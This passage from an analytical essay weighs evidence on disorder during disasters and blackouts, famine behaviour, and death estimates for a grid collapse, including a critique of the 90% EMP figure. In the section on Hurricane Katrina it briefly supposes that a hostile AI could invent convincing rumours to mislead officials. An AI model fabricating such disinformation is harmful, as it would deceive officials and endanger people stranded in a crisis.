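One exception in his work looks more like a lasting collapse. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, large numbers of people looted on the Caribbean island of St. Croix, but not in the other places the storm badly damaged. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) summarizes Quarantelli's explanation. The hurricane had destroyed most buildings and left the government almost powerless, and residents had no idea when help would come. The island also had high crime and bitter class and racial divisions before the storm. Because St. Croix is a single case, nobody can tell which of these conditions mattered most.

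### False reports after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans at the end of August 2005 and stranded thousands of people. Tierney and colleagues collected two weeks of coverage from three newspapers, which described armed gangs, rapes and looters who "ran wild". *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013) reports that the city's police chief claimed babies were being raped in the Superdome, a stadium where many people had taken shelter. Reports of multiple murders and child rape there turned out to be groundless, and of the six people who died in the Superdome, none was murdered.

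Louisiana's governor had put search and rescue first, but within three days of the storm these stories led her and the mayor to order police to go after lawbreakers instead. Tierney and colleagues say this directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, though nobody has counted how many died as a result. Fear of violence also led to killing. On 4 September, police officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people on the city's Danziger Bridge, killing two.

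Some people certainly looted, but Tierney and colleagues found no solid data on how many took part or what they took. *Disaster mythology*, which compares the press reports with earlier research, concludes that most of the reports repeated second-hand accounts. Captions on news photographs described black residents as "looting" goods and white residents as "finding" them. Some of these goods were food, water and nappies, which people needed and could not buy.

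Tierney and colleagues' study shows that officials acted on false reports, but it can't show how common those reports were, because the researchers chose typical examples rather than measuring all the coverage. In a wider collapse, with telephones and news services down, officials would find rumours even harder to check, and a hostile AI could invent convincing ones.

### Four blackouts

New York's three great blackouts went very differently, and a fourth, in the Venezuelan city of Maracaibo, lasted much longer.

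| Blackout | Start | Time without power | Recorded disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1965 | Early evening, November | Up to about 13 hours | 5 arrests for looting |
| New York, 1977 | About 9.36 pm, July | About 25 hours | Nearly 2,000 properties vandalized, 3,000 to 4,000 arrests |
| New York, 2003 | About 4.10 pm, August | Up to about 29 hours | 162 arrests for looting |
| Maracaibo, 2019 | Afternoon, March | 100 to 125 hours | Over 500 businesses looted, 570 arrests |

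The 1965 figure comes from The Village Voice's *The Night the Lights Went Out on Broadway*. Time's *The Northeast* describes people helping one another that night and farmers running milking machines from tractor engines.

During the 1977 New York blackout, looting began within minutes. SouthGATV's *On the exact same day 42 years ago* (2019) cites a government study that recorded two deaths, 436 injured police officers and close to 3,000 arrests, while Baruch College puts the arrests nearer 4,000. Even if police caught only one looter in 20, fewer than 2% of the city's roughly 7 million people took part.

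The 2003 blackout was calmer, though not entirely peaceful. New York police made 850 arrests, compared with 950 on an average summer day, according to The New York Sun's *Sea Change*. About 250 of the arrests were related to the power cut. In Toronto, police recorded 114 looting incidents, The Independent reported.

#### Maracaibo in March 2019

Maracaibo, a city of 1.6 million, lost power on 7 March along with the rest of Venezuela. It stayed calm for about 50 hours. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019), neighbours cooked their meat together before it could rot, and some shops gave away milk and vegetables.

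Then food and water began to run out. People needed ice to keep insulin and meat cold, but sellers began asking for dollars, which many did not have. Bloomberg's *Venezuela’s Oil Capital Was Ransacked When the Lights Went Out* reports that the unrest began on the Saturday, when a crowd tore through an ice factory. Caracas Chronicles dates the first looting to Sunday and says bakeries and small supermarkets were the first targets. People later carried off toys, cash machines and door frames as well as food. One looter told a reporter that she had said "we’re all hungry, even you" to the police.

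According to *Chaos in Maracaibo*, a report by the local human rights group Codhez, police and soldiers mostly stood aside during the looting, and some joined in. Looting continued even after power returned to parts of the city. It also made later shortages worse. People could still eat the food they took, but the company Empresas Polar lost 22 trucks, and one supermarket chain had 10 of its 12 branches looted.

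When another national blackout began on 25 March, people were better prepared. The Miami Herald's *Fear and despair cast shadows in Venezuela* describes armed guards at shops and residents keeping watch from rooftops with whistles by the fourth day. People spoke of plans to loot again, but the article reports no new wave of looting. By then, many shops were closed or had nothing left to take.

#### Why some cities were looted

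Poverty and resentment explain the looting in New York's 1977 blackout better than hunger does, because the looting began within minutes, before the blackout could have left anyone without food. Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City*, found more looting in neighbourhoods with more unemployment, violent crime, burglary and illegal trade. According to the History News Network, a Ford Foundation study attributed the looting to unemployment and high prices, while the historian Diane Ravitch called the looters plain thieves. These explanations are compatible, since hardship can make more people willing to steal when they see a chance.

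The opportunity to loot also varied. In 1965 and 2003 New York's power failed while many shopkeepers were still at work and could lock up or stand guard, but in 1977 it failed after most had gone home. The city was also close to bankruptcy in 1977 and had cut services. Raymond Kelly, the police commissioner in 2003, sent large numbers of officers to areas where he expected trouble, and in Police Magazine he credits this for the calm that year. He had an obvious reason to praise his own force, but the looting in Maracaibo fits his explanation. The Venezuelan government had concentrated its troops in Caracas, and Fox Business' *Venezuelan city devastated by looting during power outages* (2019) reports that no other city suffered damage comparable to Maracaibo's.

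The length of a blackout alone is a poor predictor of violence, because the 2003 blackout lasted longer than the one in 1977 but led to less violence. Length matters once supplies run out. In a 2018 survey cited by Codhez, 47% of respondents bought their food daily, so many homes in Maracaibo had little stored. Households with two weeks of food and water would probably have stayed calm for longer.

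In these cities, disorder killed far fewer people than the loss of services. Two deaths accompanied the widespread looting and vandalism of 1977, while the calm blackout of 2003 caused about 90 excess deaths, mostly from illness. Codhez lists seven deaths in one day at a Maracaibo hospital from complications that electricity could have prevented, and at least five deaths among dialysis patients. It gives no number for deaths in the looting, so there may have been some.

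### How behaviour changes as hunger deepens

Short disasters are a poor guide to what people do after months without enough food. People lose nothing by sharing meat that is about to rot, but they may starve if they share their last sack of flour.

In 1980, the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared accounts of many famines and described three stages. At first, people are restless and often share more than usual, though some protest or leave. As hunger continues, they save their strength and share only with close relatives. In the last stage, even families can break up, and the old and then the young may go without food. The accounts he used vary in quality, and not every famine follows this order.

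During the famine on Tikopia in the early 1950s, the anthropologist Raymond Firth saw food theft become common and households stop feeding more distant kin, though people went on sharing within the household.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda reached a similar conclusion about crime. Zócalo Public Square's *Famine*, a review of his history of the subject, reports that theft is a major sign of famine while violent crime generally declines. Development Education Review's *Famine* identifies food riots as another sign. Riots require people strong enough to gather and something nearby to seize, so they are more likely before starvation is advanced.

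Ó Gráda describes parents abandoning or killing children, and people selling themselves or relatives into slavery. Danny Reviews notes that there is usually little evidence of how often this happened, and that some accounts may owe as much to literary convention as to experience. Most people had other ways to cope, such as eating wild plants, borrowing money or moving away. Cannibalism is equally hard to measure. In *Eating People is Wrong*, Ó Gráda (2013) warns that both the surviving evidence and the lack of any mention in other records are difficult to interpret. In his later book of the same name, he argues that cannibalism is by no means universal in famines. Police files document cannibalism in Leningrad, but rationing continued there.

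Weakness from hunger probably helps explain why violence falls. In a 1944–45 experiment in Minnesota, 36 healthy men lived for six months on about half their normal food and lost around a quarter of their weight. They became irritable but listless and withdrawn, and thought about little except food. The men were conscientious objectors who knew when the experiment would end, so their peacefulness is weak evidence of how other people would behave. Their loss of energy is better evidence because it had a physical cause.

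Weakened famine victims remain vulnerable to people who are still well fed. Soldiers, police and armed gangs often eat first. In Ukraine in 1932–33, the brigades that searched starving farmers and took their grain were not starving themselves.

### Conflict after droughts and price shocks

The best-known systematic comparison, published by Hsiang, Burke and Miguel in 2013, combined 60 studies of how violence changes when temperature or rainfall departs from normal. It measured these departures in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the weather in a place usually varies. For each standard deviation towards hotter or more extreme conditions, the median estimate was a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups.

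Buhaug and colleagues disputed this in 2014, arguing that many of the studies overlapped and measured different things, and that a different selection of studies showed no consistent effect on civil conflict. The mechanism is also uncertain, because heat can make people more aggressive without affecting their food supply.

Dube and Vargas found that when coffee prices fell in Colombia, fighting increased in coffee-growing areas, probably because wages fell and joining an armed group became more attractive. When oil prices rose, fighting increased in oil-producing areas, where there was more to seize. A lasting collapse could combine these pressures, since most jobs would vanish while stores of grain and diesel became extremely valuable. But the study covered nothing close to a 35–60% fall in the world's harvest, so scaling up its estimates would not give a sensible forecast.

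### How many deaths violence could add

Rates of violent death give a rough idea of the possible range of violence after a breakdown. The figure for small stateless societies is an average of archaeological and ethnographic samples, which critics say over-represent violent groups.

| Level of violence | Share of population killed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World average for homicide | 0.006% | One year |
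| El Salvador, 2015 | 0.1% | One year |
| Average of samples from small societies without a state | 0.5% | One year |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 3.4% | 15 months |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 7–11% | About 100 days |

If the United States had El Salvador's 2015 homicide rate, about 340,000 people would be killed in a year. If 0.5% of the population were killed, 1.7 million people would die. A city that lost its food as completely as Leningrad could lose a quarter of its people or more. Unorganised violence would therefore probably cause far fewer deaths than hunger, perhaps between 0.1% and 1% of the population in the first year. That range is a judgement based on very different societies, and it could be too low for a country with as many guns as the United States.

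Organised violence could add far more deaths. In Rwanda, officials, soldiers and militias directed much of the killing, and radio stations encouraged it, so the genocide was not a case of ordinary people turning on one another after services failed. A collapse might weaken armies that depend on fuel and communications, or leave them as the only groups able to take food by force.

Violence can also kill indirectly. If drivers are afraid to carry grain, or repair crews won't enter a district, a few shootings could cause many more deaths from hunger and disease. The number of murders is therefore a poor measure of the harm, and no study gives a reliable ratio of indirect deaths to murders.

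Nobody has studied a large modern population that knew no relief was coming. People in Maracaibo could still hope for power within days, and Leningrad had a supply route across Lake Ladoga. Without such hope, people might start hoarding and stealing much earlier. But neighbours who expect to depend on one another for years have good reason not to cheat.

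## Estimates of deaths in a national or global collapse

The best-known estimate of deaths in a national collapse is that 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the electricity grid. That is about 300 times as many deaths as a year-long blackout would cause at Puerto Rico's average daily rate. The estimate comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that could damage electronics across a continent. William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress set up to study EMP, named a widespread cyberattack as a comparable threat.

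### How the 90% figure spread

People often trace the estimate that 90% of Americans would die to a July 2008 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*. In the novel, a year after an EMP attack, 90% of Americans are dead, only 25,000 people are alive in New York City, and the hills of North Carolina have lost 80% of their population. Bartlett asked William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million, and reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million.

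Lowell Wood, a physicist on the commission, had used the 90% figure before that hearing, in March 2005, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005). He described outcomes ranging from an ordinary blackout with essentially no deaths to the loss of 90% of the population. He also said the commission expected deaths in the "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" if the power stayed off for over a year. Forstchen may have drawn on the commission's warnings, in which case Graham was partly confirming his own commission's guess.

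A lower figure originated with Bartlett himself. At a 2004 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S* (2005), he told Wood he imagined the population might shrink by "a good two-thirds" if technology went back a century. Wood neither accepted nor rejected the number, but compared the population with that of the late 19th century.

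People soon stopped citing the low end of Wood's range. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, told Congress in *Electromagnetic Pulse* (2014) that EMP could kill 9 of 10 Americans. In *The EMP Threat* (2015), he changed this to "up to" 9 of 10. According to Physics Today's *Could an “electric Armageddon” bring civilization “to a cold, dark halt”?* (2014), he and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had also attributed the estimate to the commission in a newspaper article.

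In July 2015 Woolsey gave senators two estimates of deaths, two-thirds and 90%, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*. He attributed both to the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). But the passage of that report quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019) warns only that "many people may ultimately die". In the same article, Graham, Woolsey and Pry defended the figures by citing the hearings of 2004, 2005 and 2008. Their only calculation was a comparison with past populations.

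*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019), a review of the evidence on long blackouts, found no published model behind the 90% figure and could not validate a primary source for it. It also says that Graham's testimony contained no estimate of deaths, which conflicts with his answer to Bartlett, so the review may have relied on a different statement. Without a model, the only way to judge the figure is to work out what would have to happen for it to be true.

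### The argument from past populations

Graham and Wood reasoned that a country without electricity would shrink to the population that 19th-century technology had supported. Wood said in 2004 that the population had grown almost tenfold since the late 19th century, but the US population had grown less than fivefold, from about 63 million in 1890 to 293 million in 2004. Graham's figure of 30 million is close to the US population in 1860, two decades before New York's first electric grid.

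The result depends heavily on the year chosen. Graham, Woolsey and Pry give populations of 50 million for 1882 and 110 million for 1922, both before electricity had reached most farms. A fall from 330 million to the 1882 level would be a loss of 85%, and a fall to the 1922 level would be a loss of 67%, a difference of 60 million people.

A larger problem is that the land could have fed more people than lived on it in the past. Around 1880 the United States exported roughly a third of its wheat, and settlers were still ploughing new land. American farms now harvest more than 400 million tonnes of grain a year, about 1.2 tonnes per person. If yields fell by 48%, as Moersdorf and colleagues modelled for later years in North America, there would still be over 600 kilograms per person, more than twice what a person needs. For 90% of Americans to starve, about 96% of this smaller crop would have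 to stay in the fields, rot or remain out of people's reach.

Wood had a better argument about farm machinery. He pointed out that 70% of Americans once worked the land, compared with about 3% in 2004, and that the country no longer has the horses and mules that pulled farm equipment. Without fuel to run the machines, he said, "we would miss the harvest" and people would starve the following winter.

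The machines would be hard to replace, but the work takes less labour than one might expect. One person eats 250 kilograms of grain in a year, which grows on an eighth of a hectare at a yield of 2 tonnes per hectare. Someone with a sickle can cut that area in a little over a day, and threshing the grain by hand might take two more. The main difficulty is getting millions of workers and tools to fields far from the cities while the crop is ripe. Some diesel may also be left for the first harvest. Richards estimates that American crop stocks would last 21–22 months under strict rationing, so the country as a whole need not run out by the next winter, although a city that receives nothing would run out far sooner.

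Graham also accepted Bartlett's description of a country where almost nobody could travel except on foot. The 2019 review disputes this because the commission's own tests found only minor damage to cars. A cyberattack on the grid would probably leave most lorries working, so a lack of fuel and communications would limit deliveries more than broken engines would.

### Studies of long blackouts

More careful studies usually do not estimate deaths. Petermann and colleagues traced how a power cut in Germany would affect one service after another but did not calculate a death toll. In 2018 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, examined outages that would last weeks or months across several states. It recommended ways to prepare but gave no death toll.

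Several American studies estimate how many people might lose power in a severe solar storm, which can damage grids over a wide area. According to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, a 2013 report for the insurer Lloyd's estimated that 20–40 million people were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. John Kappenman, an engineering consultant, estimated that 130 million could lose power. The body that sets the American grid's reliability standards expected only temporary instability. The assessment concluded that readers' views of such studies depend largely on which institution they trust.

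At Puerto Rico's rate of about 8 excess deaths per million people a day, the outages in the Lloyd's figures would cause roughly 60,000 excess deaths if 20 million people had no power for a year, and roughly 230,000 if 40 million had none for two years. That rate is reasonable here because the rest of the United States could still send food, medicine and crews.

Pry's 2015 testimony shows how such findings can become exaggerated as people repeat them. He told Congress that the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a repeat of a large 1921 solar storm would black out the whole country for 4–10 years. The review gives 4–10 years as the time to full recovery and traces the figure to a workshop presentation by Kappenman, whose simulation left 130 million people, well under half of the population, without power.

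Experts also disagree about how severe the worst case is. In *Heading Toward An EMP Catastrophe*, Woolsey (2015) described a "consensus view" that EMP threatens the survival of the American people. In 2014, according to Physics Today, Oxford University researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that an electromagnetic disaster might harm millions and weaken society, perhaps worldwide, but was not yet an existential risk.

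The most detailed models of a worldwide collapse are those of harvests and trade that David Denkenberger wrote with Moersdorf, Jehn and others. They estimate how much food there would be, but not how many people would die, which depends on who gets the food.

### How long food in shops and homes would last

At the 2008 hearing, Bartlett asked whether the average city had a three-day supply of food, and Graham said that was about what the commission had estimated. This estimate leaves out the food in people's homes and the energy stored in their bodies, so it doesn't show how soon people would starve, though people often read it that way.

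If shops emptied after three days and the average home had another ten days' food, people would run out of food around the end of the second week. The ten men who died in the Irish hunger strike of 1981 lasted 46 to 73 days without food, which is a safer guide than the two to three months reported in the German hunger-strike study. On that timing, most deaths from starvation would come in about the third month. A kilogram of body fat holds about 7,700 calories, so 10 kilograms of spare fat is equivalent to roughly 37 days' food at 2,100 calories a day. Many adults in rich countries have more spare fat than that.

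The timing of deaths would vary widely, because poor households tend to have the least food at home, and small children, old people and anyone with an infection would die earlier. But officials would still have weeks to restart deliveries, and even small deliveries would give them more time. If everyone ate half as much from the first day, the food in shops and homes would last twice as long.

Countries that import food have less to distribute once shipping stops. In 2025, the United Kingdom produced food worth around 60% of what it consumed, according to the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026). This ratio is based on value, not calories, so it does not mean that British farms could feed 60% of the population. Wheat costs less per calorie than fruit or meat.

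### A country of 100 million

The table tests the 90% figure on an imaginary country of 100 million people, 80 million of whom live in towns and cities. Each row is based on a different assumption about what still works.

| What happens | Share of townspeople who die | Share of country people who die | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and outside help keep arriving, as in Puerto Rico | 0.09% in six months | 0.09% in six months | 90,000 |
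| Food still arrives, but medical care, clean water and heating fail for a year | 3–13% | 3–13% | 3–13 million |
| Towns starve as Leningrad did | 26–42% | 3–13% | 21–36 million |
| Almost no food reaches the towns, and the countryside starves too | 95% | 70% | 90 million |

The first row uses the actual death toll in Puerto Rico over six months, during which many homes got their power back. A full year without power at the same daily risk would kill about 300,000 people.

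The second row adds up four causes of death. Deaths among patients who lose powered equipment, care or insulin come to 2–3% of the population. Waterborne disease adds 1–7%. The low end assumes an epidemic like Hamburg's, and the high end assumes the worst combination of spread and treatment considered for cholera. Cold adds 0.2–2% and violence 0.1–1%. Some frail people would be at risk from several of these causes, so the sum can count them more than once and is probably somewhat too high.

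The share of Leningrad's population that died includes deaths from hunger, cold and disease, so the third row does not add deaths from cold and disease again for the towns. The row applies Leningrad's share to every town. That is pessimistic for a small town surrounded by wheat, but it could be optimistic for a very large city in a dry region, because Leningrad had rationing and a supply route across a lake.

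Even if every townsperson died, the toll would be 80%, so the last row also requires most of the countryside to starve. Refugees could cause that. If most townspeople left, they would outnumber rural residents several times over and might eat the stored grain, the livestock and the seed for the next crop. Something like this happens in North Carolina in Forstchen's novel. Such an exodus is the most plausible route to a very high toll, and it would be worst where a huge city lies close to poor farmland.

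#### What a 90% toll would require

A basic diet for all 100 million people takes 25 million tonnes of grain a year. If only 10 million survive, no more than about 2.5 million tonnes can have reached them. If the country began with four months of grain in store, the low end of estimates for the world, it would have 8.3 million tonnes, enough to keep 33 million people alive for a year. So about 70% of the stored grain would have to burn, rot, stay locked away or go to people who later died, and the next harvest would have to be almost useless too.

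Deliveries would have to fail almost completely for months. Feeding the 80 million townspeople would take about 2,200 lorry loads of grain a day. If each round trip took three days, 6,600 lorries could carry it, a tiny part of the fleet in a country that size. An attacker who kept communications and payments down might still prevent most of those trips, but would also have to stop local officials, soldiers and farmers from arranging even one in ten of them, in every region, for most of the year.

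A 90% death toll would also require damage so widespread that fewer than about one person in ten lived anywhere with working supplies. If a region with a quarter of the population kept its power and food, or got them back within two months, the national toll would be only a little over 75% even if everyone elsewhere died.

Outside help would have to be almost absent. Keeping an extra 10 million people alive for a year takes 2.5 million tonnes of grain, or about one 50,000-tonne shipload a week. Feeding the whole country would take 25 million tonnes, around 5% of the grain normally traded between countries. No ships would come in a worldwide collapse. For a national one, Graham argued in 2004 that help from the edges of such a large area could not come fast enough. This argument is convincing for the first weeks and for people far inland, but not for a whole year in a country with ports and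 neighbours.

Together, these conditions mean that almost nothing works anywhere in the country for a year and almost nobody finds an alternative. None of them is impossible, and an attacker could cause several at once. But a national death toll of 90% has no precedent in a large population. Even among Soviet prisoners of war, whom armed guards confined and starved, about 60% died.

### Repairs and improvised recovery

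Wood told the senators that after an EMP attack power might return in hours or in decades. Much of that uncertainty is about how badly the equipment would be damaged. The largest pieces are made to order, and *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* gives delivery times of one to three years in ordinary conditions. If many countries needed replacements at once, or the factories had no power, the wait would be longer. After an attack that damaged only software, crews might restart much of the grid within days or weeks, unless the attacker kept shutting it down.

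People also don't need full repair to survive. Water and sewage systems normally use only a few per cent of a country's electricity, and flour mills and grain stores use little. A grid that delivered a tenth of its usual power could therefore prevent many deaths, if operators could send that power where it was most needed. *Electricity protecting essential services* (2006) similarly argues for deciding in advance which services most need electricity and protecting those, instead of relying on the grid alone.

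Witnesses at a July 2015 U.S. Senate hearing described ways to speed up recovery. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed making the grid able to split quickly into separate areas that local power stations could keep running. Christopher Currie of the Government Accountability Office said the government was testing a replacement for one type of large equipment that crews could install within a week instead of months. Bridgette Bourge, who represented rural electricity cooperatives, wanted more recovery planning because protective measures could not guarantee that the grid would stay up.

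The highest possible toll depends heavily on how quickly crews restore power. If they reconnected people at a steady rate and finished after a year, they would have reached a fifth of the population by day 75, around when starvation deaths might become very common. A 90% toll would then be impossible if restoring power also restored water and food. At a steady rate, crews would have reached fewer than one person in ten by day 75 only if the full repair took more than two years.

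Real repairs are seldom steady. Crews tend to restore the easiest areas first and may struggle for months with the last few, so early progress could be faster than this. A determined attacker could also keep progress near zero. Russia has reversed repairs in Ukraine for four years, but Ukrainian crews have still given most people a few hours of power a day. However, they had imported equipment, and Ukraine could shoot down Russian missiles. Nobody knows whether crews could do as well against software hidden in the systems they were trying to restart.

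### The same calculation for the world

A little under 60% of the world's 8.2 billion people live in towns and cities. If they died at Leningrad's rates, and 3–13% of rural people died too, roughly 1.3 to 2.4 billion people would die in total. For the toll to reach 90%, or 7.4 billion people, everyone in towns and cities and about three-quarters of rural people would have to die.

These global numbers are even rougher than the national ones. Countries that import most of their grain could do much worse than Leningrad, while large grain exporters with few people might do much better. The rate of 3–13% is probably too high for rural people in poor countries, who already live without most of these services, but the lack of any outside help would raise the toll.

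### Why the estimates differ so much

Pry and the disaster researchers disagree about how people behave, but both expect a small disaster area to recover because the surrounding country can help. Pry told the Senate in 2005 that Hurricane Andrew would have become a much larger catastrophe if the rest of the country had also been affected. The death counts from Puerto Rico and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza support this. The evidence also supports the view that patients die first and that a very high toll would have to come mainly from hunger, as Wood assumed.

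The estimates differ most on how much food would be left. Wood said production would stop, while in the crop model North American yields fall by about 30% in the first year. The model assumes that farmers have diesel and can get to work, which might not be true. Wood ignored stored grain and the huge share of the harvest that goes to animals and fuel. The model is much more convincing on the total amount of food, but it cannot show whether that food would reach the cities because it does not simulate deliveries.

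Telephones are another point of disagreement. At the same hearing where Wood mentioned 90%, Peter Fonash, the official responsible for the government's emergency communications, said tests showed that the telephone network would be seriously disrupted but recover rapidly. A rapid recovery would make it far easier to organise food deliveries. But the tests mainly covered switching equipment, which also needs electricity, and networks have changed a lot since 2005.

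Estimates of deaths would range widely even if the harvest were known exactly, because deaths do not rise in proportion to missing food. None of the men in the Minnesota experiment died during their six months on half rations. Many Leningraders got far less than half and died within a few months. A country that delivered half of the food its people needed might therefore lose a few per cent of them in the first six months, while one that delivered a tenth could lose most. Which of these happened could depend on how many lorries were running in the second month, which no crop model or record of past blackouts can predict.

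## Who could live without the grid or industry

Some people would be much less affected if lorry deliveries stopped. In 2024, 655 million people (8% of the world's population) had no electricity, and more than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026). Two billion cooked with polluting fuels, mainly wood, charcoal and dung, which don't need gas pipes or power lines. SEforALL (2026), an organisation that promotes energy access, reports that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but population growth meant that the number without it fell by only 11.5 million.

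These figures are a poor measure of self-sufficiency, and farm surveys are a better guide. A family in a shack with no grid connection on the edge of Lagos buys all its food, while a Nepali farmer with one light bulb may grow nearly everything she eats.

### People on small farms

Lowder, Sanchez and Bertini, in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, used national censuses and surveys to count more than 608 million farms. Five in six are smaller than two hectares (about three football pitches), according to FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food* (2021). That makes about 510 million small farms. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, cites an older FAO report that put 2 billion people on 475 million such farms, or 4.2 per farm. At that household size, those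 510 million farms would be home to about 2.1 billion people, a quarter of humanity.

Small farms produce about a third of the world's food. The FAO estimates 35% by value, ranging from 80% in China to a few per cent in some other countries. *How much of the world's food do smallholders produce?*, by Ricciardi, Ramankutty and colleagues, counts calories instead, using surveys and censuses from 55 countries. According to TABLE's *How much food do smallholders produce*, the study found that small farms supply 30–34% of food on 24% of the farmed area. Its data cover only about half of world production, and the countries are those with suitable data, not a random sample.

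ETC Group's *Small scale farmers and peasants still feed the world* (2022) defends civil society groups' much higher estimate that small producers feed about 70% of people. The estimates differ partly because the higher one also counts fishers, herders and many farms above two hectares. The lower estimate is safer for judging survival because it comes from recorded harvests.

If small farms grow 32% of the world's food and are home to 26% of its people, they produce about 3,600 calories a day for each person living on them. These people currently sell much of that food. If they kept all of it and lost 35% of the harvest, they would have about 2,300 calories each per day. With a 60% loss they would have about 1,400, too little to live on for long. Many of these farms already use few industrial inputs, and losses in the crop model were smaller in Africa, so the actual loss would probably be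 closer to 35% than to 60%.

### Why few small farms are self-sufficient

Averages can hide a great deal of hunger because yields without fertilizer differ between crops. If small farms use 24% of the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, each has about 0.7 hectares on average. A household of 4.2 people needs just over a tonne of grain a year, so it has to harvest 1.5 tonnes per hectare, or nearly 1.7 if it also saves seed. Unfertilized wheat at Broadbalk yields only 1.0 tonnes per hectare. Flooded rice often yields 2 or more without fertilizer, because microbes in the water and mud add nitrogen, so a family could live on a rice paddy of this size but not on a wheat field.

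Many farm families also buy food. They sell grain at harvest to pay debts or school fees, then buy some back months later at a higher price. Others grow coffee, cocoa or cotton. Farmers who plant hybrid maize buy new seed each year, and many farmers in Asia use as much fertilizer per hectare as those in Europe.

But small farmers have some advantages. Farms under two hectares have few opportunities to join corporate supply chains, according to the International Land Coalition's *Research findings from the land inequality initiative*. That keeps many small farmers poor, but they would also lose less if those chains broke. They grow more than 80% of the world's rice and about 60% of its cassava and millet, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Smallholder farmers, agricultural sustainability and food security*. People can prepare all three with a mortar and a fire. Cassava roots keep in the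 ground for a year or more, so families can store them without a barn, and they are harder to steal because they have to be dug up.

### Local crops and national self-sufficiency

Pekka Kinnunen and colleagues modelled how far food would have to travel if everyone got it from as near as possible. FoodNavigator's *COVID-19 and self-sufficiency* (2020) reported their finding that local crops could meet the demand of less than a third of the population. Depending on the crop, 11–28% of people could get the amount they now eat from within 100 kilometres, while 26–64% would need to get it from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

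These shares are not estimates of who could survive. The model keeps today's diets, so a city that eats imported wheat counts as dependent even if there is surplus maize nearby. It also leaves about three-quarters of all maize for animals, biofuel and other uses. Both assumptions understate how much local food hungry people would have. But the model also uses today's yields, which depend on fertilizer and pumps, so it overstates how much food could be grown without them.

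Kinnunen told FoodNavigator that storage may matter more than local supply in the short term, because harvests are seasonal. A village that lost its outside supplies just after the harvest would have most of a year's food in store, but just before the harvest it might have almost none.

Jonas Stehl and colleagues compared what 186 countries produce with what their people would need for a healthy, sustainable diet of seven food groups. Only Guyana produces enough of all seven, and only one in seven countries produces enough of five or more, according to the University of Göttingen's *International cooperation needed for healthy sustainable diets* (2025). Six countries, mostly in the Middle East, don't produce enough of any group.

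People can live for years on a poor diet, so a country that produces too little of one food group won't necessarily starve. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces about 15% of the meat its people would need for the recommended diet, but few Congolese would starve for lack of meat. The six countries that fall short in every food group are in much more danger.

### A rough range

The table gives estimates of how many people could feed themselves from the start of a worldwide collapse. The percentages are judgements, and each one applies to the people remaining after the row above.

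| Step | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| People on farms under two hectares | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Have enough land, even with lower yields | 40% | 80% |
| Have their own seed, tools and water | 50% | 80% |
| Manage to keep their harvest | 50% | 90% |
| Small farmers who could feed themselves | 210 million | 1.2 billion |
| People on larger farms who could | 40 million | 200 million |
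| Herders, fishers and foragers who could | 20 million | 100 million |
| Total | 270 million | 1.5 billion |
| Share of humanity | 3% | 18% |

The first percentage is uncertain because the average small farm is close to the minimum size. The second depends on how many farmers save seed and can water their crops without a pump, and the third depends on how many hungry people arrive. About 400 million people live on the larger farms, and very roughly 200 million are herders, fishers or foragers. The table uses an estimate of 10–50% for the share of each group that could live without the grid or industry.

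One check on the total is the population in 1800, when the world fed about a billion people without industry, though past populations are an imperfect guide to what the land could feed now.

If only these people survived, 82–97% of humanity would die. That is far more than the 1.3 to 2.4 billion deaths suggested by Leningrad's death rates, because it counts everyone else as dead, even though many of them would get stored grain, find work on a farm or receive food from relatives.

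### Where people would have the best chance

Distance from a large city would probably matter most. A city of ten million would need the land within 100 to 140 kilometres to feed itself, so villages in that area could expect many hungry people to arrive, while few would be likely to reach a mountain valley a week's walk away.

The next need is water, so people with a spring or a shallow well have an advantage. Climate matters too, since people in the wet tropics need no heating and can plant in most months. Farmers in Canada or Kazakhstan have far more land each, but they get one harvest a year and have to survive the winter first.

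A farmer who already works with a steel hoe loses little when the diesel runs out, and the hoe lasts for years. An Iowa farmer with 200 hectares and no horse might be able to work only one or two of them by hand, but that would still feed a family that had suitable seed.

Skill is the most disputed factor. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well. Explorers in the Australian desert ate nardoo, a local plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless prepared correctly. She doubts that modern survivors would be so helpless, because they would have books, tools and neighbours. A popular survival handbook she checked contained nearly all the knowledge those explorers had lacked.

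A handbook would help most where people had stored food to live on while they learned. A beginner who plants too late or loses the crop to insects may not discover the mistake for months, and a family without stored food gets only one attempt.

### What remote villages would lose

Refugees are the most immediate danger to people who can feed themselves. A village of 500 with a year's grain could feed itself and 500 newcomers for six months, and might gain useful workers. If 5,000 came, the food would last about a month.

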